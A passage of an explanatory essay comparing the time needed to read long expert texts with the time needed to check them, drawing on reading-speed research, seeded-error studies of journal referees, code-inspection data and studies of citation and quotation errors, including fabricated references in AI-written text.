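# How Long It Takes to Check a Long Argument, Compared with Reading It

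## What does checking an argument involve that reading it does not?

A long expert text, such as a research paper, an engineering assessment or a mathematical proof, usually contains an argument, which is a conclusion and a chain of reasons for believing it. Each step in the chain is one inference, which is right or wrong given what comes before it. The text also includes citations to evidence elsewhere, and often calculations. A careful reader learns what the argument is, but not necessarily whether it works. Journal referees, auditors, judges hearing expert witnesses and ordinary readers with a decision to make all have to settle that second question somehow, usually in less time than they would like.

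Reading time is how long a person takes to go through a text once and understand what it says. Checking time is how long a person takes to test, to a stated standard, whether the steps, citations and calculations are right. The definition has to include the standard because "I checked the references" can mean either that the cited articles exist or that each one supports the sentence that cites it, and the second takes far more work to establish. A checker mostly hopes to find or rule out serious flaws, which are errors that would change the conclusion or remove its support, unlike a misspelt name in a footnote.

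### Reading, judging plausibility and checking

Suppose a medical report contains this sentence, with a citation: "In the main trial the drug cut deaths from 4% to 2%, so giving it to 10,000 patients would save 200 lives a year."

*So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a 2016 review of speed reading by Keith Rayner and colleagues, defines reading as processing a text to recover the intended meaning of each word, phrase and sentence. A person who has done that knows what the author claims, whether or not the claim is true.

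Most people who read a sentence have a feeling about whether it sounds right. Psychologists call this a judgement of plausibility. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* adopts one earlier definition of plausibility, the degree of fit between a scenario and what the reader already knows. According to Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, this judgement is part of ordinary comprehension, takes little effort and does not depend on the reader's goals. Effortful evaluation is a further step, which readers take only if they are willing to spend the time.

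An eye-tracking experiment suggests how little time the automatic judgement of accuracy takes. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025) showed 20 medical students a series of clinical statements, some accurate and some not (one inaccurate statement blamed type 2 diabetes for bruising around the eyes). When the students read for comprehension, they spent about 0.4 seconds longer re-reading the inaccurate statements, even though the comprehension questions did not require them to know which statements were accurate. When they skimmed, the difference shrank to under a tenth of a second and was no longer statistically significant.

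So careful readers get a kind of warning with almost no effort, but it depends on what they already believe. The students slowed down at statements that contradicted things they had learned, but they would presumably have missed a wrong number from a trial they had never heard of. Readers' beliefs may also be wrong. Abendroth and Richter tested people on claims about disputed scientific topics such as biofuels, and found that they made more mistakes over false claims when the claims agreed with their own views. In another of their experiments, which did not ask people to judge truth, people were slower to respond "yes" after false claims than after true ones when the claims went against their beliefs. When the claims suited their beliefs, there was no significant difference. A reader who already agrees with a report's conclusion therefore gets a weaker warning about false claims that support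 it.

To check the drug sentence, the checker has to open the trial report and look for the 4% and the 2%. The report may give those figures for hospital admissions rather than deaths. The arithmetic is right, since 2% of 10,000 is 200, but "a year" follows only if the trial lasted a year. If it lasted two, the figure should be about 100 a year. Re-reading the sentence would not reveal this error, because the error doesn't make it any less clear or plausible.

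The difference between reading and checking is clearer in mathematics, because a proof consists of little besides steps. Mejía-Ramos and Inglis argued in 2009 that a person who reads a proof to understand it already assumes that it is correct, a point that *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) takes up. Someone checking the proof sets that assumption aside. *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) describes a mathematician who believes a theorem because a well-known author asserts it, but still goes through the proof as if the theorem were in question.

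(The vocabulary is a trap here. Psychologists of reading use "validation" for the automatic reaction, while Selden and Selden use it for the deliberate test of a proof. "Judging plausibility" and "checking" keep the two apart.)

### The work of checking

*Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought* (Selden and Selden, 2000) describes what mathematicians think about as they check a proof. A proof about every number *x* may begin "Let *x* be a number". Most mathematicians will notice, without putting it into words, whether *x* has appeared earlier in the proof. If it has, it may no longer stand for an arbitrary number and the proof may cover only a special case, so they look back closely at any hint of this. They also recall definitions, examine how the author has applied earlier theorems and sometimes build subproofs that the author left out. When Selden and Selden wrote out all of this for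 one short calculus proof, the result was much longer than the proof.

Selden and Selden observe that some mathematicians are not satisfied with a proof until they have gone through all of it in one unbroken train of thought, and that they start again from the beginning if interrupted. They conjecture that this is because some errors lie within a single passage while others lie in how distant passages fit together, so a checker has to keep the first half in mind while checking the second. They base this on experience and present it as a question for research. If they are right, checking a whole argument takes longer than the total time needed to check its parts separately.

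Outside mathematics the work is more varied. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, breaks down what it takes to find out whether a scientific text is reliable. With the details filled in, the list runs roughly as follows:

- Find the central claims. A paper may state the same claim in the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion in slightly different words, and the checker has to decide which version to test.
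- Locate the evidence for each claim, which may be in a figure, an appendix or somebody else's article.
- Recover the assumptions, including those the author never wrote down. The drug sentence assumes that the 10,000 patients resemble the people in the trial.
- Test whether the evidence supports the claim, as opposed to the author merely asserting that it does. Here the checker goes through the steps, opens the cited sources and redoes the calculations.
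- Judge whether the methods suit the question.
- Keep track of limitations, contradictions and open questions, which an author may admit in one paragraph and ignore in the next.

Among other things, a checker who opens the sources looks for quotation errors, which are citations of real sources that do not support the claims attached to them. A reader cannot detect these errors from the text alone.

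Ma's list is less useful for finding evidence that the author left out. If a second trial of the drug found no benefit and the report never mentions it, each item in the report can pass its test and the conclusion can still be wrong. To find the missing trial, the checker has to search the literature independently, and it is hard to tell when that search is complete.

Going outside the text seems to be expensive for machines too. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of generating a misleading article with a language model to the cost of fact-checking it with an AI agent. For articles by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, generation cost 1.38 US cents on average and fact-checking 17.89 cents, or 13 times as much. For articles by the cheapest models, the ratio was above 100. Web searches accounted for about two-thirds of the fact-checking cost. These figures compare checking with writing, and in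 money rather than time, so they don't directly measure how long checking takes a human reader. They are consistent with finding the evidence being a large share of the work.

According to Ma, people find checking slow because of the form of the text. An author has in mind something like a network of claims, evidence, assumptions and the dependencies among them, but writes it as a single sequence of sentences, in an order that suits the story. The author leaves out assumptions because listing them would be tedious, and reduces a dependency between two claims to a "therefore" or a "moreover". The checker has to rebuild the network before testing any of it.

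Each referee, reader or AI system that wants to verify the text has to reconstruct the argument's structure, even though the author has already worked it out. If this takes two hours and 50 people do it, they spend 100 hours on reconstruction alone, before testing any steps. A later checker could save time by using an earlier one's notes, but to the extent that they rely on those notes without testing them, they are trusting the earlier checker's work instead of checking the argument. Ma proposes that authors should publish the structure along with the prose, but acknowledges that nobody has yet fully tested whether this would make checking take less work. The breakdown comes from an analysis in a position paper and includes no timings, so it identifies the extra work involved in checking but not how long that work takes.

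### How fast people read

Reading time, by contrast, has a good baseline. Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis, *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300, so the popular figure of 300 is too high for most people. Brysbaert excluded studies of proofreading and of studying for fact retrieval, so the average describes people reading for understanding or enjoyment, not looking for mistakes.

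People read technical text more slowly, largely because its words are longer. To correct for word length in English, Brysbaert multiplies 238 words per minute by 4.6, the average number of letters per word in non-fiction, and divides by the average for the text being read. For an article with an average of 5.1 letters per word, this gives 215 words per minute. Word length does not seem to explain the whole drop, though. For a pair of difficult passages with 5.4 letters per word, the formula predicts 203 words per minute, but the readers in the original experiment read at only 182.

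Re-reading may account for some of the rest. Soltan and colleagues tested medical students, who read short case descriptions at 202 words per minute and spent more than twice as long re-reading words as reading them the first time.

| What the reader is doing | Words per minute | Time for 10,000 words | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming clinical text for the gist | 471 | 21 minutes | Soltan and colleagues |
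| Reading average non-fiction | 238 | 42 minutes | Brysbaert |
| Reading clinical text for comprehension | 202 | 50 minutes | Soltan and colleagues |
| Reading difficult passages | 182 | 55 minutes | Brysbaert |
| Studying a text | 54 | 3 hours 5 minutes | Brysbaert |

The times assume that the reader keeps the same pace for all 10,000 words, which is optimistic because most of the measurements come from short texts read in a laboratory. In one experiment Brysbaert describes, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation, while students who read it at home reported taking 69 minutes.

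The last row comes from an experiment in which the same people read matched texts at 189 words per minute when they did not have to study them. The experiment shows that a change of purpose alone can more than triple the time. But studying time is not a measure of checking time, because people who study a text are trying to remember it, and someone can memorize the drug sentence without opening the trial.

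### Measuring a checker

How useful a review is depends on how many errors it finds as well as how long it takes. To measure how many it finds, researchers need texts in which they know where the errors are, so they usually insert the errors themselves. These are called seeded errors. Software engineers used the same method in the 1970s, when they added known bugs to a program and counted how many the testers caught.

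Suppose a researcher takes a report with 20 correct calculations, alters five so that they are wrong, and gives the report to a reviewer. The reviewer marks four calculations as wrong, three of which were altered and one of which was correct. The detection rate is the chance that a review reports an error that is present, estimated here as 3 out of 5, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the chance that a review reports an error where there is none, estimated here as 1 out of 15, or about 7%. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who marked all 20 calculations as wrong would have a detection rate of 100% without having distinguished the wrong calculations from the correct ones.

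The 60% is a rate per error. Some studies count per document instead, which can give very different results. If the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each of the five errors, independently, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A study that counted a document as caught whenever the reviewer reported any of its errors would therefore report a rate of 99%. If a document has only one error, both rates are 60%.

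Seeded errors also have a weakness. They test how well people find the errors that researchers think to plant, which may be easier to spot than the errors experts make by accident.

### A 10,000-word report

An expert report of 10,000 words might have an argument with 30 steps, 40 citations and 20 calculations. At 238 words per minute, a person can read it once in about 42 minutes. A slow reader in the normal range needs 57 minutes and a fast one needs 33, and technical vocabulary would lengthen all three times.

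The report has 90 items to check. Reading it takes 42 minutes, an average of 28 seconds per item, which is hardly enough to find a cited article, let alone the relevant passage. How much longer checking takes depends on the standard applied, what the checker already knows, whether the sources are available and how tightly the 30 steps depend on one another. Many people who have to judge such a report will settle for a limited review, which is too short or too narrow to check every step, citation and calculation. Some will do a spot check, fully checking a small sample such as five of the 40 citations.

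## How many errors do careful readers and reviewers find, and in how much time?

A person who spends 42 minutes reading the 10,000-word report will notice some errors, because a statement that clashes with what a reader knows tends to slow the reader down. But psychologists have studied this since the early 1980s, mostly with texts much shorter and simpler than an expert report, and have found that readers often miss such errors.

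### Errors that readers miss

In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most said two, although they knew that Noah took the animals. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The wrong name has to belong to someone similar to Noah, since people easily notice the error when the question names Nixon. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit found in 1991 that people still missed the errors in many distorted questions when the experimenters had told them to watch for distortions.

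Readers have many chances to make the same mistake in an expert report. An author might write "relative risk" where the source has "absolute risk", or name the right research group but the wrong trial. A reader who knows the difference can still miss the error.

To notice the error in the Moses question, people have to compare the question with something they remember. Arthur Glenberg, Alex Wilkinson and William Epstein removed that requirement in *The Illusion of Knowing* (1982) by putting the contradiction in neighbouring sentences of the text. They told readers to look for contradictions and asked them afterwards how well they had understood. Many readers missed the contradiction and rated their understanding as high. Readers' sense that they have followed a text is therefore weak evidence that it is consistent, even when they were looking for contradictions.

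Proofreaders slow down at different words depending on which errors they are looking for. In *Task Effects Reveal Cognitive Flexibility* (2014), Elizabeth Schotter and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they read sentences for comprehension and then as they proofread. When the errors were misspellings that weren't real words, proofreaders spent their extra time mainly on rare words. When the errors were real but wrong words, such as "trial" for "trail", they also spent more time on words that were hard to predict from context. This suggests that reading slowly to find one kind of error doesn't automatically help find other kinds, so someone who has carefully checked a report's arithmetic may have learned little about its citations.

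### Contradictions in a published trial

Experimenters wrote the errors in those studies, but Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, used errors already present in a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure. The report contained dozens of discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that cannot both be true. One table gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3, when it is −7. Another reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group.

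The researchers asked 260 people in seven countries to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures, with no time limit. Half were medical students, and the rest ranged up to professors. Of the participants who recorded their time, half took 20 minutes or less.

Together, the authors and the participants identified 39 discrepancies, which made 10,140 possible detections across the 260 readers. Readers made 474 of these, a detection rate of 4.7% per discrepancy. Counted per document, the rate was 38%, since 62% of readers found no discrepancies. Most readers (82%) missed even the most commonly noticed discrepancy. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that runs from 1 to 4.

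Even among participants who were not students, the median number of discrepancies found was zero. Participants who had published research and had spent at least the median time found 11.5% of the discrepancies. The scoring was generous, because a reader who marked several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for all discrepancies of that type in the table.

How people used their 20 minutes may explain more. When Cole and colleagues asked afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the report's main tables. Although they had been told to check the report, many had been reading it instead, comparing the two groups of patients or working out what the results meant.

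Not all of the discrepancies were serious flaws, and the researchers could not agree on how to rank them. But after seeing an annotated copy, 49% of the participants who gave an opinion said the trial's conclusion was wrong, and 22% said it was right.

People with practice can do much better in about the same time. Three scientists who had co-written the first study read 100 other trial reports for *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015), spending a median of 23 minutes on each. They and a senior colleague then agreed on a list of 479 discrepancies. The published counts imply that the average scientist, working alone, had found about 46% of these, ten times the rate of the 260 readers.

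Part of the gap comes from how the two studies calculated their figures. The list of 479 leaves out whatever all four people missed, so 46% is an upper limit. In the first study, the authors had already analyzed one paper at length, and the readers still found two discrepancies the authors had missed. The rest of the gap probably comes from experience. The three scientists had examined trials this way before and knew what kinds of contradictions to expect, such as subgroups that don't add up to the total.

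The same counts suggest that errors vary widely in how hard they are to see. Only one of the three scientists found each of 299 discrepancies, two found 78, and all three found 69. If every discrepancy had been equally difficult and every scientist equally good, the first two counts would imply that all three found only about seven. So some errors were obvious to anyone who looked, but many were visible to one person in three or fewer. The senior colleague then noticed another 33 that the three scientists had missed.

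The 23 minutes spent looking for contradictions gave a useful warning about unreliable reports, but one much too crude to settle whether a given report was sound. Fifty of the 100 reports had since been retracted, mostly for misconduct or error, which the scientists did not know as they read. They found at least one discrepancy in 84% of the retracted reports and in 48% of the others. A reader who distrusted any report with three or more discrepancies would have flagged 70% of the retracted reports and 34% of the rest.

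### What journal referees find

Journal referees should find more errors than ordinary readers, because an editor has asked for their judgement, they can take their time, and they usually know something about the methods. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports the largest test of referees, a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, designed to find out whether training helps.

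The researchers took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work, and disguised them by removing the authors' names and changing the titles. They inserted nine major errors and five minor ones into each paper. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study and had three weeks to review each one. After the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, a second received a package to study at home, and a third received nothing. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

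*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports results for 607 reviewers. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Part of this small rise may be due to dropouts, since reviewers who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

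Reviewers differed widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all reviewers had the same 29% chance of catching each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4, so some reviewers were evidently much better than others, or tried harder.

In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation, a flawed way of deciding which patients got which treatment, more often than any other error. Trial methodologists treat this as a basic defect. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Schroter and colleagues say that editors should not expect reviewers to catch errors about the context of the study in particular. Catching these presumably requires knowledge of earlier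 work, which a reviewer cannot get from the paper itself.

The reviewers were better at judging the papers than at listing their errors. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers correctly recommended rejection, although they had found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors. A reviewer needs to find only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, and these papers had nine. At a detection rate of 24% per error, a reviewer would have about a 91% chance of catching at least one of the nine, if the chances were independent. If a paper had only one serious flaw, the chance would be 24%. Most papers that reach a good journal presumably have closer to one serious flaw than nine, so for anyone relying on a review, the 76% rejection rate is probably less informative than the 24% detection rate.

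These figures can understate how many errors referees are able to find, because some referees stop once they have found enough to justify rejecting a paper. In an earlier *BMJ* experiment with eight seeded errors, one reviewer listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. The reviewer described the episode years later in a letter to Times Higher Education. But stopping early can't explain the results for reviewers who did not recommend rejection. They had no reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than the others.

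Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn published that earlier experiment in 1998. They altered a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, about half of whom replied. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and none found more than five, as *The Peer Review Process*, a review of the subject, also notes.

William Baxt and colleagues got a similar result the same year at another journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* they wrote a paper about an invented trial of a migraine treatment, put major and minor errors in it, and sent it to the journal's reviewers. About 200 returned reviews. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who recommended revision found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. The most direct evidence on serious flaws is that 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the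 results failed to support the conclusions.

These experiments agree quite well, with referees reporting between a quarter and a third of major errors. But all three come from medical journals, and none of the published summaries gives a false alarm rate, so we don't know how many of the reviewers' other complaints were mistaken. Some *BMJ* reviewers also found through literature searches that the test papers were based on published articles. Schroter and colleagues say these reviewers either assumed the papers must be good or looked harder for the deliberate errors.

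### Training, experience and help

Training helped reviewers find about one more major error per paper. On the second paper, reviewers given the home package found 3.14 major errors and those who attended the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later the differences were smaller (3.37 and 3.18, compared with 2.71) and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The participants had expected more from the training, and 81% of those who answered the question after the workshop thought their reviews would improve.

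Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and reached much the same conclusion, that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, looked at randomised trials of other ways to improve peer review. Checklists made no clear difference to the quality of the final manuscript. Adding a reviewer who looked only at the statistics did improve it, though both trials took place at a single Spanish journal. That result is at least consistent with the proofreading experiments, where people found what they were looking for.

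To test whether qualifications predict good reviewing, Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank, formal training in statistics and most other factors they tested did not predict the ratings. The ratings are an imperfect measure of error detection, since an editor can easily admire a review for its tact and structure without knowing what it missed. At the same journal, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the ability to find deliberate errors in a test manuscript, which leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

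One reader, Kulstad (2007), pointed out in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* that the study had not examined the rather obvious variable of how long each reviewer had spent.

### Hours per review

In the *BMJ* trial, untrained reviewers spent an average of 108.5 minutes on the third paper and trained reviewers spent 116.9, according to Bruce and colleagues. The difference could easily be due to chance. Times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes in both groups. Reviewers reported their own times, which include writing the review.

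Suppose the test paper had 3,000 words, a common length for a report of a medical trial. A medical student reading for comprehension at 202 words per minute would finish it in 15 minutes. The reviewers took about seven times that long and missed two-thirds of the major errors.

Referees say they spend longer than that. When Mark Ware surveyed scholars across many fields in 2008, they reported a median of five hours and a mean of nine for their most recent review. A 2018 survey by Publons, a company that kept records of peer reviews, also found a median of five hours. Respondents estimated these hours from memory, perhaps generously, and the averages mix short medical papers with long technical ones. Mathematicians differ from other referees in that they may keep a proof for months. No one knows what share of errors these longer reviews catch, because the surveys did not use papers with planted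 errors.

In *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?* (1998), Nick Black and colleagues found that quality ratings of real reviews at the *BMJ* rose with the time spent up to about three hours, but not beyond. They did not assign the times at random. A reviewer may need five hours because the paper is difficult or because they know too little about the subject, and either could hide a real benefit from the extra two hours. They also measured the quality of the review rather than the number of errors found. Among the 260 readers of the stem cell paper, people who spent longer found more errors, but the correlation was only 0.22.

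A simple model gives some idea of how much time thorough checking might need. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows it from search theory, which naval analysts developed in the 1940s for hunting submarines. It assumes that in every minute of looking, a checker has the same chance of finding an error that they have not yet found. After *V* minutes the detection rate is then

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*),

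where *κ* is the average time needed to find an error that is present. The untrained *BMJ* reviewers found 2.71 of nine errors in 108.5 minutes, which makes *κ* about 303 minutes. To reach a detection rate of 90% they would have to look for 2.3 times that long.

| Who was looking | What they looked for | Time spent | Detection rate per error | Time for 90%, on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 readers of one trial report (Cole and colleagues) | Contradictions in tables and figures | 20 minutes | 4.7% | 16 hours |
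| Three practised scientists (Cole and colleagues) | Contradictions anywhere in a trial report | 23 minutes | 46% at most | 1 hour 26 minutes at least |
| Untrained *BMJ* reviewers, third paper (Schroter and colleagues) | Major errors of method | 108.5 minutes | 30% | 11 hours 37 minutes |

The last column is an untested extrapolation and is probably too optimistic. In the model, all errors are equally hard to find, but the discrepancies in the 100 trial reports plainly were not. Checkers find the easy errors first, so each further hour yields less than the formula predicts. They also get tired, and a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge would miss some errors however long they looked. Black's plateau at three hours also suggests that the extrapolation is too optimistic. Still, the comparison between the rows suggests that practice at one narrow task is worth many hours of general scrutiny.

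### Code inspection

Software engineers have better data than anyone who checks prose on how fast reviewers work and how many errors they find. They have inspected programs by reading them since the 1970s, and the defects they miss often show up soon afterwards, when the program fails to compile or gives the wrong answer in a test. Researchers can therefore get an approximate list of the real errors without planting any.

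In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs, from developers following the Personal Software Process. Developers using this process log their time and every defect they find, and review their own designs and code before testing. Those who reviewed faster removed a smaller share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, design reviews caught nearly two-thirds of the defects and code reviews more than half.

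At eight words or symbols to a line, reviewing 200 lines of code an hour is about 27 words per minute, a ninth of the speed at which adults read non-fiction. The conversion is rough because code differs from prose. At that rate, checking the 10,000-word report would take six and a quarter hours, and if the code result carried over, a checker would still miss nearly half of the errors.

There are good reasons to think it would not carry over to reports. The developers were reading their own programs, so they knew what each line should do, whereas someone checking another person's report has to work that out first. On the other hand, authors may miss their own mistakes, which would give an outside checker an advantage. A program and its specification contain nearly everything a reviewer needs, while a report cites other documents, which may take longer to find than the sentence citing them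 took to read. Many coding defects are slips of a few familiar kinds, and programmers keep lists of the ones they tend to make, but no such list covers a false premise or a missing trial.

The measurements also depend on testing. Nobody can test a report by running it, so the errors that a reviewer of prose misses may never come to light, and the reviewer gets no feedback to learn a suitable speed from. The direction of the effect is the part most likely to apply to prose, since even people who know how to check, working on material that suits checking, find fewer errors when they hurry.

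### Reviewing professional work

We can learn little from the seeded-error studies about reviewing the spreadsheets, legal memos and engineering plans that experts outside universities have to approve. The best-known time for reviewing such work comes from *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark for AI models (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected realistic tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts in each occupation to compare work by humans and AI models. The experts saw the original request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and justified the ranking in detail.

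Lijo quotes figures from the paper's appendix of 109 minutes to review the work and 404 minutes to produce it, a ratio of 27%. The 109 minutes is the time graders took to make a comparison, which Patwardhan and colleagues used as a stand-in for review time when they estimated how much labour AI could save. People who cite the ratio sometimes mistake it for the share of time needed to check an expert's or an AI's work.

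Grading differs from checking in ways that could make the figure too high or too low. A grader may have to read several deliverables and write an explanation, which a manager approving one document would not. But a grader can also rank a deliverable last because it ignores an instruction, without checking the formulas in its spreadsheet. The experts considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and the paper does not break down their time.

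How much the graders missed is unknown, because nobody seeded errors in the deliverables or audited them independently. The only sign that the task was hard is indirect. Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is surely about taste, such as which slide deck looks better, so the 71% can't be converted into a detection rate.

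This gap also affects the estimates of time saved, which assume that the review catches every bad draft. In the simplest workflow, an expert has the model GPT-5 draft the work, reviews the draft and redoes the task if the draft is unsatisfactory. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that this makes the expert 1.12 times as fast, or 1.39 times if the expert lets the model try repeatedly. Lijo points out that review time alone limits the gain. The draft takes about 4.5 minutes and the review 109, so even if every draft were perfect, the expert would be at most 3.6 times as fast. If the experts were as fallible as the *BMJ* referees, some of the time saved would come from approving work that they should have rejected.

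Newer figures cover the whole job, including review. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used the 220 public GDPval tasks to compare experts working alone with experts using AI. The recorded time for the second group included writing prompts, waiting for the output, reviewing it and correcting it. Experts with AI spent about 23% less time on average, weighted by each occupation's share of the economy. Quality did not obviously suffer, since an AI judge found that GLM 5.2, the strongest of the five models tested, equalled or beat the AI-assisted deliverables only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. But the study gives no separate time for review, and the judge compared whole deliverables without counting the errors that the experts had left in them.

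## How long does it take to check the citations and the calculations?

The times in those studies cover whole reviews, so they don't show how long any one part took. The time needed to check citations and calculations is easier to estimate, because a checker can count them and test them one at a time.

A citation can fail in three ways. The source may not exist, it may not support the claim, or it may support the claim but be weak evidence for it. *Citation integrity in the AI era*, a proposal for medical editors, distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. According to the proposal, software can help flag citations that may not support their claims, but a human editor has to decide whether they do, because a genuine article may describe different patients or justify only a weaker conclusion.

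### Does the source exist?

If a cited article is real, a search for its title is usually enough to confirm that it exists. Software can do this for a whole reference list. The program described in *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) took at most 35 seconds per paper on 100 long conference papers.

Showing that a source does not exist takes longer. A search may fail because the title contains a typing error or the database doesn't cover the journal. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, a critique of an article with suspect references, lists the searches behind each accusation: Google Scholar for the exact title, then for similar titles, then Google, PubMed and the DOI registry Crossref, and finally the journal's website, to see what it had printed on the cited pages.

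Most suspicions about references turn out to be wrong or unprovable. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, started with 464 suspect references and confirmed only 30 as invented after hand-checking. If each check takes five minutes, checking all 464 takes about 39 hours, or about 77 minutes for each invented reference found.

How common invented references appear to be depends heavily on how researchers count them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 111 million references with large databases of titles. Some real references always fail to match, so they used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of peer-reviewed biomedical papers and 1.91% in a repository of social science working papers.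 Of the invented references in a set of biology preprints, 85.3% remained in the versions that journals published.

A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), gives much lower figures. It found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one of every 458 in 2025 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Papers in Zhao's biomedical sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% would mean roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Topaz and colleagues presumably counted only references they could identify as fabricated, whereas the excess of failed matches may include real sources that are hard to find. Both studies show the problem growing fast. So does *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), which found nearly 300 affected papers at three computational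 linguistics conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent conference.

Citations in text straight from an AI model can be much worse. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT. The share of case citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Fabrication rates also differ between tools. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a test on one surgical topic, DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 references, while OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool, fabricated none of its 47.

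### Does the source support the claim?

A citation normally names an article but not the page. If the 4% and 2% from the earlier drug example are in the trial report's abstract, the checker may finish in a minute. Otherwise, they may be in a table, a footnote or an appendix, and the checker may have to read the entire report before calling the citation wrong. Even a confirmed number may have a qualification elsewhere in the report, for example that the 2% applies only to patients who finished the treatment.

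Researchers who have checked the citations in published medical articles find a lot of errors. They count as a "quotation" any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, including 11.9% that were seriously wrong. Its update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), pooled 46 studies and estimated that 16.9% were wrong, including 8.0% that were seriously wrong.

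The drop comes from a change in how errors are counted, and the error rate itself has not changed detectably since the 1980s. An article cites each of its references 1.56 times on average, and some of the older studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references, which inflates the rate. When Baethge and Jergas applied the corrected count to the original 28 studies, they got 17.0%, almost the same as the new figure. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had made a similar correction and estimated 14.5%.

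Some of the errors are trivial, such as writing of 42 patients where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious error, the source does not support the claim at all. For example, a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A serious quotation error may not seriously weaken the argument, since the claim may be a passing remark. Still, one quotation in twelve or thirteen is seriously wrong, which makes such errors about 30 times as common in medicine as invented references, even on Zhao's higher estimate. An automatic check for invented references takes seconds, but somebody has to open the source to find the more common quotation errors.

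AI-written reports seem to have the same weakness. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that write investment research, 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One report said that the British competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the authority's page that it cited gives the date as 3 November.

### Minutes per citation

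Baethge and Jergas say that double-checking a quotation is often straightforward, but they give no times. Student editors at law reviews check footnotes against the cited documents. One journal at American University expected 170 hours a semester from its junior staff in 1999, but those hours also covered proofreading and office work, so they can't be converted into minutes per footnote.

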